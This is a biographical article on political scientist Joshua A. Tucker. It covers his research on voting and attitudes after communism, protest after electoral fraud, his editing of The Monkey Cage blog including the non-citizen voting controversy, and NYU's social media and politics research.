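# Joshua A. Tucker: from post-communist elections to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics

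## Education and research on voters after communism

Joshua A. Tucker is a political scientist at New York University (NYU) who studies how citizens vote, protest and form political opinions. He became known for his research on post-communist countries, the states of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union that communist parties ruled until 1989–1991. Since the early 2010s he has worked mostly on social media and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

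Tucker earned a BA in social studies from Harvard in June 1993 and won the Thomas Hoopes Prize for research. He completed a master's in international studies at the University of Birmingham, in England, in December 1994 and a certificate in intensive Polish at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków in July 1996. He later drew many of his cases from Poland. Harvard awarded him a PhD in political science in November 2000 and its Edward M. Chase Dissertation Prize in 2001. His CV lists him as an instructor at Princeton from 2000 and an assistant professor there from 2001 to 2006. He moved to NYU as an associate professor in 2006, became a full professor in 2011, and now holds a named chair there.

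In 1999 the Midwest Political Science Association gave Tucker and Ted Brader its award for the best paper by a graduate student at the previous year's conference. Tucker's first book came out in 2006. That year the American Political Science Association's section on elections, public opinion and voting behavior gave him its Emerging Scholar Award, which goes to the top scholar in the field within ten years of the doctorate.

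### Voting on the economy when the parties are new

Economic voting is the tendency of voters to reward or punish parties for the state of the economy. Political scientists learned most of what they know about it in the United States, where there are two main parties, so good times that help the party in power must hurt the other one. The first elections after communism had many parties, most of them new, and some moved in and out of government within a single term. Writers on economic reform tended to assume that voters would turn against whichever government put them through the painful change to a market economy. Others doubted that anyone would find a pattern, including the scholars Bunce and Csanadi, who wrote in 1993 that "the structure of post-communism is the absence of much structure".

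In *Regional Economic Voting* (2006), Tucker argues that there was a pattern in how parties' results varied with regional economic conditions, but that it did not center on governing parties. The book compares two models. In the Referendum Model, voters judge the incumbent, so governing parties should do better in the parts of a country where the economy is stronger. In the Transitional Identity Model, voters judge parties by their relation to the change of system, whether or not they are in office. "New Regime" parties, the ones most closely identified with the move away from communism, should do better where the economy is stronger, and "Old Regime" parties, the heirs of the former ruling parties, should do better where it is weaker.

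The second model is based on what parties argue about, which in an established democracy is mostly who can best manage an economic system that everyone accepts. In Poland or Russia in the 1990s, the system itself was in dispute, and every adult remembered a different one. Voters who had done well could credit the transition and support the parties that stood for it. Voters who had lost their jobs or savings could turn to the old ruling party's successors, which they associated with a time before those troubles and knew more about than most of the opposition.

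To test the models, Tucker compiled economic, demographic and electoral data for the regions of Russia, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic, covering twenty presidential and parliamentary elections between 1990 and 1999. Regional data let him test whether each party's support rose or fell with local economic conditions, whereas national data would have given him only one observation per election. Dmitri Mitin, reviewing *Regional Economic Voting* (2007), singled out this choice and judged that comparison across regions was detailed enough to detect patterns shaped by local economies.

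Multiparty results are awkward to analyze, though. The parties' shares in a region must add up to 100 percent, and none can fall below zero. Ordinary regression, which fits a straight line to each party's share on its own, respects neither limit. Jonathan Katz and Gary King had proposed a model that did, but it demanded a lot of statistical expertise and computing power once more than three parties were running. Tomz, Tucker and Wittenberg (2002), in *An Easy and Accurate Regression Model for Multiparty Electoral Data*, offered a simpler route. The analyst picks one party as a reference and models the logarithm of every other party's share relative to it:

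ln(share of party j / share of reference party) = a_j + b_j × (conditions in the region) + error_j

This log ratio can take any value, so it can be modeled with a linear equation, and converting the predictions back always gives positive shares that sum to 100 percent. The equations are then estimated jointly by seemingly unrelated regression, which takes into account that one party's unexpected gain in a region is usually another's loss. Tomz and colleagues found that their version predicted votes and seats as well as the Katz–King model. The same volume of the journal *Political Analysis* carried another seemingly unrelated regression model, by John Jackson. *A Fast, Easy, and Efficient Estimator for Multiparty Electoral Data* (Honaker, King and Katz 2002), also in that volume, set out a quicker way to run the original Katz–King model.

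In the book, Tucker estimates for each party how confident one can be that the economy moved its regional vote in the predicted direction. This let him compare the number and proportion of parties that supported each model. He counted 49 incumbent parties, 40 New Regime parties and 29 Old Regime parties, with some overlap that shows where the two models differ.

| Type of party | Number | Referendum Model | Transitional Identity Model |
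|---|---|---|---|
| New Regime, in government | 21 | Better where the economy is stronger | Better where the economy is stronger |
| New Regime, out of government | 19 | No prediction | Better where the economy is stronger |
| Old Regime, in government | 9 | Better where the economy is stronger | Better where the economy is weaker |
| Old Regime, out of government | 20 | No prediction | Better where the economy is weaker |
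| Neither type, in government | 19 | Better where the economy is stronger | No prediction |

Across a wide range of tests, the Transitional Identity predictions held more consistently than the Referendum ones. The regional patterns were present in the earliest elections and grew stronger over the decade. Whether a communist successor party had reformed made little difference. Incumbency alone explained rather little. In a working paper that preceded the book, Tucker (2005) reported that the economy's effect on governing parties depended largely on whether they were New Regime, Old Regime or neither.

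The models make opposite predictions only for the nine Old Regime parties that were in government, so the book pairs the Polish parliamentary election of 1997 with the Hungarian one of 1998. In both countries a party descended from the old communist rulers led the outgoing government, the Democratic Left Alliance in Poland and the Socialists in Hungary. These parties should have been strongest in prosperous regions if voters were holding a referendum on the government, but strongest in struggling regions if voters still saw them as the old regime, even after four years of running the economy. The direct comparisons favored the second prediction. Nine parties is a small sample, however, and the broader count is stronger evidence.

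The political scientist Susan Stokes argued instead that voters in a transition might see hard times as a sign that reform was working and reward the reformers. Tucker looked for this pattern in the regional results and found no evidence of it, even in the earliest Polish elections.

A harder problem is that regional results do not show how individuals voted. A poor region may favor the ex-communists without its poorest residents doing so, and Tucker specified that winners and losers behaved this way "in the aggregate". He also said that his results did not refute what scholars had found in established democracies. He and Andrew Owen, then at Princeton, later tested both models on individual Polish voters in the elections of 1997, 2001 and 2005. Their draft, Owen and Tucker (2007), *It's a Multifaceted Economic Effect, Stupid!*, separated the question of whether the economy had improved over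 the past twelve months from the question of whether it had improved since the collapse of communism, a distinction surveys had rarely made.

The time frame mattered a great deal. People who thought the last twelve months had gone well tended to favor incumbents, as the conventional theory predicts. But views of the whole period since communism predicted support for a range of parties according to their type. For Old Regime parties in government, the two effects worked in opposite directions, and the long-term effect could almost cancel out even a strong short-term one. Some New Regime parties in opposition also gained from people who thought the past year had been good, which is hard to explain with the conventional theory. The survey evidence therefore supports the book's central idea, but it also suggests that incumbency matters more than the regional data had indicated. However, the evidence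 comes from one country, and mostly from elections held after the decade the book covers.

### Living through communism

If voters in the late 1990s still grouped parties by their ties to the former communist regime, that regime might also have had a lasting effect on what people believed. Tucker studied this question for years with Grigore Pop-Eleches, a political scientist at Princeton. They published their first article on it in 2011 and a book, *Communism's Shadow*, in 2017.

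In *Communism's Shadow*, Pop-Eleches and Tucker (2017) used surveys from the first two decades after communism and found that citizens of post-communist countries were, on average, less supportive of democracy and markets than people elsewhere, more supportive of state-provided welfare, and no more supportive of gender equality. Pop-Eleches and Tucker chose these four subjects to match tenets of Marxist-Leninist doctrine: the single-party state, the planned economy, social protection and the official commitment to women's rights.

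The book's main contribution is to distinguish two explanations for this legacy of communism. People might hold such views because of *living in a post-communist country*, in which case anyone who had watched an economy collapse, as many did in the 1990s, would think less of markets. Or they might hold them because of *having lived through communism* and absorbed the regime's values. Tucker pointed out in ZOiS's *Meet the Authors* (2018), an interview with a Berlin institute for research on Eastern Europe, that the two explanations imply different futures. If conditions explain the attitudes, they should converge with those of other countries as conditions do, but if experience of communism explains them, the gap will close only as older generations die.

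Most earlier studies had covered only post-communist countries, so they could not compare them with the rest of the world. Pop-Eleches and Tucker drew mainly on the World Values Survey, a series of opinion surveys repeated in many countries. They added surveys by the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and separate data from Hungary and from Germany, where East Germans can be compared with West Germans. Their charts cover 24 post-communist countries, counting East Germany as one. They first measured the gap between these countries and the rest of the world, then checked how much of it remained after accounting for conditions before communism (such as literacy or earlier experience of democracy), conditions under it, and the economic and political troubles that followed.

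The test of whether living through communism shaped people's views uses exposure, the number of years a person had spent under a communist regime. Older people usually had more exposure, so the effects of age could easily be mistaken for those of exposure. Comparison with people of the same age in countries that were never communist helps separate the two, as does the fact that communism arrived in Russia a generation before it reached Poland. Even with age held constant, more years under communism went with less support for democracy and markets and more support for state welfare. The link was strongest for years lived under communism as an adult, which is surprising because research elsewhere has tended to find that people form their political views when young.

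*Communism's Shadow* compares exposure to communism to sunburn, an analogy that Şener Aktürk called brilliant in a review of the book. Just as an hour in the sun does more damage at noon than in the late afternoon, a year under Stalin had a stronger effect than a year in the milder Hungary of the later decades. Religious observance could act like sunscreen. Observant Catholics resisted the regime's lessons about democracy better than others did, and observant Muslims better resisted its lessons about markets. Among Muslims who regularly attended services, an additional year of communism had no effect on attitudes to markets.

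Gender equality was an exception to the pattern. Exposure in adolescence was associated with more support for it, as the theory predicts, but exposure in adulthood was associated with less. Tucker suggested in the ZOiS interview that schools were where communist regimes came closest to practicing the equality they preached. Adults saw that political leadership and family life stayed traditional even as women entered universities and the workforce. This explanation is plausible, but the authors arrived at it after seeing the result.

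According to the book, communism's effect on support for welfare looks durable, while its effects on attitudes to democracy and markets appeared to be fading as the new systems became established.

Aktürk, a specialist in ethnic politics at Koç University in Istanbul, admired the book but found some of the statistical discussion tedious and thought it left out legacies that may matter more than attitudes. Former party officials went on to dominate politics and business in many of these countries, and Soviet policy recognized dozens of languages and gave ethnic groups their own territories. In a study of 26 European countries, Aktürk and Yury Katliarou traced the better parliamentary representation of Muslim minorities in post-communist states largely to communist-era institutions for ethnic diversity. The authors had anticipated the objection about omitted legacies, writing that four sets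 of attitudes had already required "a fairly long book". Their answer is fair up to a point, and the objection concerns the book's scope more than its findings.

The data are a firmer limit, because the World Values Survey covers a changing set of countries from one wave to the next and asks only a few questions on each subject. Nearly all of the surveys also date from after 1989, so no one can compare the same people before and after the collapse. The collapse itself is therefore a third possible explanation for their attitudes. Tucker conceded to ZOiS that living through the transition might have left its own legacy and that studying it would take a different research design. Pop-Eleches thought the evidence pointed away from this explanation, because attitudes were much alike in countries that went through economic ruin in the 1990s and in those that did fairly well. That similarity is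 evidence against the depth of the slump as the cause, but weaker evidence against the shock of seeing a whole order disappear, which all these countries shared.

### Why a stolen election brings people into the street

Serbs in 2000, Georgians in 2003, Ukrainians in 2004 and Kyrgyz in 2005 turned out in huge numbers to defend election results, although they thought less of democracy than people elsewhere. Each time, the president or his chosen successor lost power. Most explanations of these "colored revolutions" focused on elites: Western governments and foundations, opposition leaders who had learned from one another, and rulers who had failed to secure their own regimes. In "Enough!" (*Perspectives on Politics*, 2007), Tucker asked instead why ordinary people joined in.

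He started from the collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all acted together but each person has reason to leave the work to others. A driver who refuses to bribe a policeman, for example, may face a demand for a larger bribe or a night in a cell, and refusing will not make the police any more honest. So the driver pays, as nearly everyone else does, and a government that most people resent goes unchallenged.

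Tucker argued that fraud changes this calculation if it is "major", meaning that people believe it altered who won. Everyone suffers the same abuse on the same day, so nobody has to wonder whether others share the grievance or when to act on it. Theorists call such an event a focal point. Because many people are likely to protest at once, each runs a smaller risk of punishment. The possible reward is also larger, because reversing the fraud would remove the government, while refusing to pay a bribe would at most save some money. Protesters also have a deadline, because the matter has to be settled before the supposed winners take office.

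Tucker acknowledged an obvious gap in the argument. Once 100,000 people are in the square, the next person can stay home and still enjoy the same result. Fraud explains why people in general are more likely to protest after it than on an ordinary day, but not why any particular person joins.

Tucker's argument implies that protest should be more likely when people are more certain that fraud occurred, when their grievances are older, and when protests at home or in similar countries have recently succeeded. A failure or an armed crackdown should discourage the next attempt. Tucker suggested that the unsuccessful protests in Belarus in 2006 might make protest in Russia less likely in 2007. New leaders should also expect little patience. On this reading, Ukrainians had protested more against the old government's abuses than for Viktor Yushchenko, the candidate it had cheated, so he could not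 count on their lasting loyalty.

Four successful revolutions are limited evidence because they cannot show how often major fraud occurs without a revolution following. "Enough!" noted that history offers many such cases and left them to later research. It also predicted that autocrats in the region could learn from the revolutions to falsify results before election day. Tucker (2009) suggested on the political science blog The Monkey Cage that this lesson might be one legacy of the colored revolutions. Fraud before election day is harder to see, and so gives people less to rally around.

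Tucker returned to the link between electoral fraud and protest several times. In 2016, when Donald Trump was alleging that the American presidential election would be rigged, he wrote a post explaining the link in general terms. The blog ran it again as Tucker (2019) when Venezuelans were protesting against President Nicolás Maduro. He also built a formal model of elections and protest with Andrew Little and Tom LaGatta (Little, Tucker and LaGatta 2015). In the model, elections make peaceful changes of government possible by producing information that everyone can see. An extension explains why reports of fraud so often feature in protests after a vote. By then he was also using social media data to study protest.

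### The Jordan Center

Tucker became director of NYU's Jordan Center for the Advanced Study of Russia in 2016. His research had largely moved on to social media by then, but in 2019 he and Noah Buckley published a comparison of how ordinary Russians and the Russian elite saw the United States, the European Union and Ukraine before and after the annexation of Crimea. The Jordan Center's website still listed him as director in 2026.

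## The Monkey Cage: writing political science for the public

The Monkey Cage was a group blog on which political scientists explained their research and used it to comment on the news. Its name comes from H. L. Mencken, who called democracy "the art of running the circus from the monkey cage". John Sides, a political scientist at George Washington University, helped found the blog in November 2007 with his colleagues David Park and Lee Sigelman, according to Sides (2011), *The Political Scientist as a Blogger*. Economists were already prominent policy bloggers, but political scientists had largely stayed away from blogging, according to Columbia Journalism Review. An item by the journalist Ezra Klein convinced Henry Farrell, another political scientist at the university, that readers wanted political science, and Farrell encouraged Sides to provide it.

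Some accounts of Tucker's career call him a co-founder of The Monkey Cage, but his own CV lists him only as co-author and co-editor from 2009 to 2019. UNC Alumni's profile of Sides, *John Michael Sides '96*, mentions five co-founders, which may include people who joined later.

The Week named John Sides its Blogger of the Year in 2011 (*John Sides and The Monkey Cage*). Tucker's CV records the same prize as an award to the blog. GW Today's *Academic Blogging* reported that the judges credited Sides with some bravery because blogging had hurt other academics' careers. TIME listed the blog among the 25 best of 2012 and praised its "academic myth busting" of campaign coverage (*The Monkey Cage*, 2012). The blog also won prizes for the best group blog in international studies in 2015 and 2016. Sides told The GW Hatchet, George Washington University's student newspaper, that by the summer of 2013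 the blog averaged about 200,000 views a month, and twice that in election season.

### The Washington Post years and Good Authority

In August 2013 The Monkey Cage (2013) announced that it would become part of The Washington Post. Sides and Tucker gave the terms in the comments under the announcement. The contract was for three years, and either side could then leave. Tucker said they had negotiated a year's exemption from the newspaper's paywall, after which access would stay free for anyone with an American university, government or military email account. Other readers could see 20 articles a month, and links from Twitter and Facebook would not count toward the limit. The Post would help with copy-editing, headlines and graphics, and Sides said its editor had told them to keep doing what they were doing.

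Many readers congratulated them, but some objected. Mark Hallerberg, who recommended the blog to students in Germany, thought the paywall would cut off readers outside the United States. Paul Gronke, a political scientist, predicted that the interests of readers, advertisers and editors would now come first, and that the blog would stop promoting public interest in research. Sides answered that reaching a larger public was the whole reason for the move. Some readers also feared for the comment threads, which Sides admitted were a downside of the deal. Two months after the move, Gelman (2013), a statistician at Columbia who contributed to the blog, reported mixed feelings. He had heard that readership was much higher, but the comments were fewer and worse, and posting now felt like writing for a newspaper.

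The partnership lasted six years beyond its first contract. In *A transition for TMC (The Monkey Cage)* (2022), a farewell in The Washington Post, the editors said the partnership would end on December 31 because the newspaper had decided to invest in other areas. They thanked the thousands of scholars who had written for them and several foundations and universities that had paid for the work. The successor site, Good Authority, opened in September 2023 with a welcome from Sides and Kim Yi Dionne, another Monkey Cage editor.

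Tucker had stepped back from editing by then, and *About The Monkey Cage* (Sides, 2019), a masthead page, lists him as on leave. He still writes for Good Authority on subjects including Russian elections, TikTok and, in 2026, the effect of state-controlled media on the AI models behind chatbots.

### Posts on Russia and Ukraine

Tucker was the blog's specialist on the post-communist world, and part of his job was to bring in other people's work. In March 2014, as Russia was taking over Crimea, the blog ran Snegovaya (2014), *How Putin's worldview may be shaping his response in Crimea*, by a doctoral candidate at Columbia. The post carried Tucker's byline but opened with a line in which he introduced Snegovaya as the author. That spring ASEEES, the main American association for scholars of the region, recommended the blog's coverage to its members in *The Monkey Cage on the Washington Post*.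 Its recommendations included Tucker's guide to the scholarly commentary on Ukraine and a post by his co-author Grigore Pop-Eleches and Graeme Robertson on whether Crimeans wanted to join Russia. Tucker also wrote for other outlets, including The New Republic and Al Jazeera English, where he and two colleagues published an early piece on Twitter's role in the 2013 protests in Turkey.

On December 9, 2011, days after a parliamentary election in Russia had gone badly for the ruling party and set off street protests, the blog published an earlier post, Tucker (2011), *The Beginning of the End of the Putin Regime*. Tucker opened by mentioning his own research on protest after electoral fraud, then forecast that the protests would probably not stop the new parliament from sitting or Vladimir Putin from returning to the presidency. He based this on a comparison with Ukraine in 2004, where the Supreme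 Court had refused to ratify the result and ordered a new vote. Nothing like that was happening in Russia, where the opposition had no credible alternative leader and the ruling party was unlikely to split. These obstacles all concern elites, which Tucker's article "Enough!" had set aside to explain why ordinary people join protests.

The post ended more boldly, with the claim that the opposition had "come of age" and that the protests signaled the beginning of the end of the regime "as we have known it". The American Prospect ran the text too, under Tucker's name. But guests' posts also appeared under his byline, so the byline alone does not prove that the forecast was his.

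The cautious part of the post's prediction held up, as the new parliament sat and Putin won the presidency in March 2012. The bold part was wrong, at least as most readers would have understood it. The regime became more repressive after 2012, rather than weakening under pressure from the street as the post had predicted. Putin was still in power in 2024, when Tucker wrote on Good Authority that he would win another six-year term. Alexei Navalny, a leader of the 2011 protests, died in prison that February.

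### Why scholars should write for the public

When Tucker made the case for public writing, American political science had reason to worry about its reputation. Members of Congress had repeatedly tried to cut the discipline's National Science Foundation funding, and an amendment by Senator Tom Coburn had restricted it for a time. The American Political Science Association (APSA) set up a task force on the problem, and APSA's *Task Force on Improving Public Perceptions of Political Science's Value* lists Tucker and Sides as members. They wrote *APSA as Amplifier* (Nyhan, Sides and Tucker 2015) with the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who was also on the task force.

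They argued that the association should stop looking for one winning message. Research on public opinion suggested that such a message was unlikely to work, since even presidents have great difficulty moving the public with speeches. The association's members also disagree too much to settle on one. They pointed out that economists owe their influence to individuals and small organizations that offer useful advice, and hardly at all to the American Economic Association. APSA should therefore help members who want to write and let audiences decide which of them succeed. They cited political science blogs as an example of influence without central direction.

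Nyhan and two colleagues made four recommendations. Bloggers should be able to lift the paywall on a journal article they are writing about. APSA should train scholars to write for general readers, and it should give prizes for contributions to public debate. The fourth, which they thought the most important, was that universities should count public engagement as service when hiring and promoting faculty. Many political scientists feared that such work would count against them. They opposed having APSA certify some blogs as official because this would cause quarrels and tie the association to whatever those blogs published.

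In *Get the Word Out! How to Bring Your Expertise to the Public*, Tucker (2016) gave similar advice to scholars of Eastern Europe and Eurasia. He reasoned that they owe the public some of what they learned because somebody else paid for their education. He also argued that plain language improves research, since it forces authors to work out what they are trying to do and whether they have done it. He told them to write for a reader who is interested in the subject but has never taken a university course in it, to tie the research to something in the news, and to approach editors without waiting for an invitation. He also advised them to look for things that every specialist takes for granted and few outsiders know, such as the tendency of proportional representation to produce more than two parties.

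Tucker thinks area specialists have both the worst and the best chance of reaching the public, because editors rarely care about distant countries, but hardly anyone else can explain one when it is suddenly in the news. A post by Oxana Shevel on the history of the Crimean Tatars had drawn more than 40,000 views in March 2014, and one by Kimberly Marten on Putin and the Russian doping scandal more than 140,000. Most journal articles get far fewer readers. But Tucker picked these posts because they did well, and page views don't measure whether anyone understood an issue better or made a wiser decision. The idea that audiences will find the best voices is also an assumption, and the most-discussed post in the blog's history is evidence against it.

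### The post on non-citizen voting

On October 24, 2014, eleven days before the midterm elections, the blog published Richman and Earnest (2014), *Could non-citizens decide the November election?*. Jesse Richman and David Earnest, of Old Dominion University, wrote that most non-citizens do not register or vote, but enough do to change close races. The post summarized a journal article, Richman, Chattha and Earnest (2014), *Do Non-Citizens Vote in U.S. Elections?*, whose abstract says non-citizens' votes likely gave Senate Democrats the 60th seat they needed to pass health care reform.

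The data came from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey with 32,800 respondents in 2008 and 55,400 in 2010. About one percent said they were not citizens. The researchers could check some answers against voting records, and they used these records and the respondents' own reports to estimate that between 1.5 and 11.3 percent of non-citizens had voted. Nationwide, that meant between 38,000 and 2.8 million ballots, according to the Early Voting Information Center's *Did non-citizen votes deliver NC to Obama*. The wide range reflects how few people the estimate rested on. In 2008 the researchers had confirmed the votes of only five self-described non-citizens.

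Three days later the political scientist Michael Tesler answered on the blog with *Methodological challenges affect study of non-citizens' voting* (2014). He used a version of the survey that questioned the same 19,533 people in 2010 and 2012. Of the 105 who said in 2012 that they were not citizens, 20 had said in 2010 that they were. People very rarely lose American citizenship, so some of them must have selected the wrong answer. Of the 17 who said in 2012 that they were non-citizens and had voted, seven had said in 2010 that they were citizens.

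If one citizen in a thousand mistakenly ticks the non-citizen box, about 32 of the roughly 330 apparent non-citizens in a survey of 32,800 people would be citizens. Most of those 32 could easily have voted legally, which would be more than enough to produce five confirmed votes even if no real non-citizen voted.

John Ahlquist and Scott Gehlbach, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, raised another problem in a guest post. The survey asked people whether they were registered to vote but didn't specify the United States, so a Mexican citizen registered in Mexico could truthfully say yes. They noted that records confirmed the registrations of only 14 of the 75 non-citizens who said in 2008 that they were registered.

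Richman and Earnest replied in a further post, now in the archive of Good Authority. Their best argument concerned the 85 people who had called themselves non-citizens in both years, since few would make the same mistake twice. Ten of these said they had definitely voted in 2012. They also pointed out that non-citizens' reported turnout fell from 8 percent in 2008 to 3.5 percent in 2010, as one would expect of real voters in a midterm year. The first point weakens Tesler's explanation, but the ten votes were not confirmed, and people often claim to have voted when they have not. The second point does not show that the voters were non-citizens, because citizens who ticked the wrong box would also vote less in midterms.

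In 2015 the political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere and his co-authors published a critique in the same journal as the original article. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Non-citizens not voting* (2016), the critique argued that the finding depended on an implausibly low rate of error in the survey. Recorded cases are also very rare. Michigan Public (2024) cites a survey in which election officials from 42 jurisdictions with many immigrants reported about 30 suspected non-citizen votes among 23.5 million cast in 2016. Richman and Earnest had argued that surveys often indicate more illegal behavior than detected cases do. That may be true, but it does not make an estimate based on five votes reliable.

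The editors responded publicly by publishing the critics and then a reply from Richman and Earnest. They added a note to the reply about the headline, which Richman and Earnest said they had not proposed. The editors explained that whichever main contributor handled a guest post usually wrote its title, but they did not name the person in this case. Ahlquist and Gehlbach, recalling the blog's promise to make sense of the circus of politics, wrote that the post had "added to the circus". By then it had drawn 3,345 comments, compared with a total of 50 for nine other recent posts. In a second commentary, the Early Voting Information Center, Gronke's center at Reed College, suggested that political scientists who write for the public may need an editor. A firmer editor might have changed the headline and the timing, but the central claim had already passed peer review at a journal.

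Conservative outlets such as Breitbart took up the post within days. Richman (2016) noted in *Some thoughts on non-citizen voting* that Donald Trump was quoting the research at campaign events in October 2016. Richman stood by the study but urged people to read its critics. After the election Trump claimed that millions of non-citizens had voted, and a group of political scientists wrote an open letter on the evidence. Richman declined to sign because he thought the letter misdescribed his work, but in *Dear Signers of the Open Letter* he agreed that his study "DOES NOT support" Trump's claim. His disavowal did little to stop people using the study, and a later article featured by the Social Science Research Council described it as "canonical" among conservatives.

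## From the SMaPP lab to the Center for Social Media, AI, and Politics

In "Enough!", Tucker had argued that people join protests after a stolen election partly because they expect many others to do the same. Surveys are a poor way to test this because interviewers usually reach protesters after the event, when the protesters already know how many people came. Tweets are timestamped, so researchers can follow a protest hour by hour. Tucker made this point in a 2013 New York University press release, *New project to examine social media's impact on political attitudes and behavior*, where he described such messages as "real-time accounts of protests documented by the participants themselves". He added that, despite the anecdotes, scholars knew little about whether social media helped people take part in politics.

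Tucker and three other NYU professors began the Social Media and Political Participation (SMaPP) lab in 2012. Jonathan Nagler, also a political scientist, was an expert in statistical methods and the study of voting. John Jost, a psychologist, wanted to know what moves people to act together. Richard Bonneau, a biologist, planned to adapt machine-learning models from genomics to each user's history of posts. Behavioral scientists had long surveyed hundreds or thousands of people, and the four hoped to study tens of millions. On May 1, 2012, a day of Occupy Wall Street protests in New York, they collected more than 80,000 tweets.

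NYU's Research Investment Fund gave them $95,000 for the year starting in July 2012, according to Tucker's CV. In September the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $999,997 over three years through a new program for interdisciplinary research, and it later added $199,322. Tucker was a co-principal investigator on that grant and the principal investigator on the next large one, $757,142 from NYU's Global Institute for Advanced Study for 2015 to 2018, which extended the work to other countries. NYU's *Social Media and Political Participation* lists researchers at Facebook and Microsoft among the members.

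### Protests in Istanbul, Kyiv and Paris

In late May 2013, people in Istanbul protested against a plan to replace Gezi Park, beside Taksim Square, with a shopping center. The police used tear gas, and the protest grew into demonstrations against the government. The lab started collecting tweets on May 31. Pablo Barberá and Megan Metzger, then doctoral students at NYU, wrote up the first results for The Monkey Cage within a day, and *Twitter and the Turkish protests* (Barberá and Metzger 2013) followed two days later. The lab then gathered its blog posts into a report, *A Breakout Role for Twitter* (SMaPP 2013).

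By then the collection had passed 22 million tweets. The protesters' main hashtag, #direngeziparkı, had appeared more than 4 million times, and #occupygezi 1.9 million times. After three days, #direngeziparkı had reached 1.8 million, while the best-known hashtag of the 2011 Egyptian revolution had appeared in fewer than a million tweets in total.

The location and language of the tweets were more informative than their number. On the first day, about 90 percent of the tweets that carried a location came from inside Turkey, and 50 percent came from Istanbul. An earlier estimate for Egypt was that only 30 percent of those tweeting were in the country. About 88 percent of the Turkish tweets were in Turkish. Barberá and Metzger concluded that Turks were mostly informing one another, at a time when Turkish television was barely covering the protests.

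A third post, written with Sandra González-Bailón of the Oxford Internet Institute, looked at whose messages spread. One percent of users received about 80 percent of all retweets, and three quarters of users received none. Many of the most retweeted people were celebrities or public figures, but 37 percent had ordinary-sized followings. The post called these users "hidden influentials" because they had a great deal of influence in this conversation but hardly any on Twitter as a whole.

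About 15,000 users tweeted from Gezi Park itself. The report took this as a sign that online activity spilled over into the street, and called for more research. CSMaP, the center that later replaced the lab, now introduces the report by stating without qualification that online activity "has a spillover effect into offline action". The data don't establish this, because the protesters who tweeted from the park might have come without Twitter.

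The lab also studied Ukraine's Euromaidan protests, which began in Kyiv that winter after the government backed away from an agreement with the European Union. Tucker, Metzger and four colleagues described the role of social media there in the *Carnegie Reporter* in 2014. In *Tweeting Identity?* (2016), Metzger, Bonneau, Nagler and Tucker used people's choice between Ukrainian and Russian on Twitter to study national identity during the crisis. Metzger and Tucker reviewed the research on digital media and Euromaidan for *Slavic Review* in 2017.

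*Social Networks and Protest Participation* (2019), which Jennifer Larson wrote as lead author with Nagler, Jonathan Ronen and Tucker, compared protesters with similar people who had stayed away, which none of the earlier work had done. They studied the march in Paris in January 2015 that followed the killings at the satirical newspaper *Charlie Hebdo*, and used location data from tweets to identify users who had been there. They then mapped the Twitter connections of both groups of users, and the connections of those connections, in a network of 130 million accounts.

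The study tested the theory that people decide whether to protest partly by learning what others intend to do, and that their place in a network determines what they learn. If so, protesters should have more ties to one another than non-protesters do. They did, on each of four measures: direct ties, ties through a shared contact, mutual follows, and triangles of three connected users. The last two matter because they are more likely to reflect real friendships than a one-way tie to a celebrity.

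Tucker's CV lists three prizes for the article. The *American Journal of Political Science* named it the best article it published that year, and the American Political Science Association's sections on political networks and on information technology each gave it an award.

A headline in CSMaP's *News & Commentary* summarized the result as "You're More Likely to Protest if Your Friends Are Protesting, Too". The result could also arise because people who care about the same causes follow one another and would each have marched anyway. A comparison at a single event cannot fully separate the two explanations. The Paris march was also unusual because the French government supported it and world leaders walked in it. Marchers ran little risk of arrest, whereas fear of punishment was central to Tucker's account of the colored revolutions.

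### Russian accounts in the 2016 election

During the 2016 American presidential campaign, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans. Many people suspected that these "trolls" had helped elect Donald Trump. The lab had already found that the accounts relied more on local news than on invented stories. It was harder to establish whether they changed anyone's mind, because that required knowing what particular people saw and what they thought before and after.

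The lab happened to have such data, having surveyed the same Americans several times during 2016 with permission from nearly 1,500 of them to link their answers to their Twitter accounts. Gregory Eady led the analysis, which *Nature Communications* published in 2023 with Tucker as the senior of six authors. The team worked out which posts from the Russian accounts could have appeared in each person's feed, then checked whether people with more exposure had changed their views more than others or voted differently.

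One percent of the users accounted for about 70 percent of the exposures to posts from the Russian accounts. People who identified strongly as Republicans saw far more of these posts than others did, and most of them were already likely to vote for Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen about four of these posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The study detected no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

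This is good evidence against a large effect on Twitter users in general. It is weaker evidence about the people who saw the most, because one percent of 1,500 is only about 15 people. A survey of this size could also miss a small effect that still mattered in an election decided by fewer than 80,000 votes in three states. The researchers did not assign exposure at random, so they relied on statistical adjustment to make the more and less exposed users comparable. They also measured what was available in a user's feed rather than what the user read, and errors of that kind tend to make a real relationship look weaker.

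The study did not cover other parts of the Russian operation. The agency also worked on Facebook and Instagram, and Russian intelligence officers stole and leaked Democratic emails that filled the news for weeks. News of the campaign may also have done harm by leading Americans to doubt that their elections were honest. The survey ended with the 2016 election, so it could not measure that effect.

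Some of the things the group has studied did have a sizable effect. Kevin Aslett and colleagues, including Tucker, asked people to search online to check whether news stories were true. According to CSMaP's *Annual Report 2023–2024*, searching made people about 20 percent more likely to believe false stories. The effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality sources.

### The center and its funders

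On October 10, 2019, NYU announced the Center for Social Media and Politics, with Tucker, Nagler and Bonneau as co-directors. In CSMaP's *NYU Launches Center for Social Media and Politics* (2019), Nagler said the center mainly aimed to understand how information spreads within and between platforms, how it affects people's political beliefs and behavior, and how leaders respond. The center would also support the SMaPP lab and planned to add about a dozen management, support and research positions.

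The Knight Foundation, which funds journalism and research on democracy, gave NYU's center $5 million. The center was one of five new ones that Knight funded at that level, as part of a $50 million effort to build a field of research on technology and democracy. The Charles Koch Foundation matched the gift. Both grants ran from September 2019 to August 2025. Smaller sums came from Craig Newmark Philanthropies ($929,531), the Hewlett Foundation ($750,000) and the Siegel family's foundation ($450,000).

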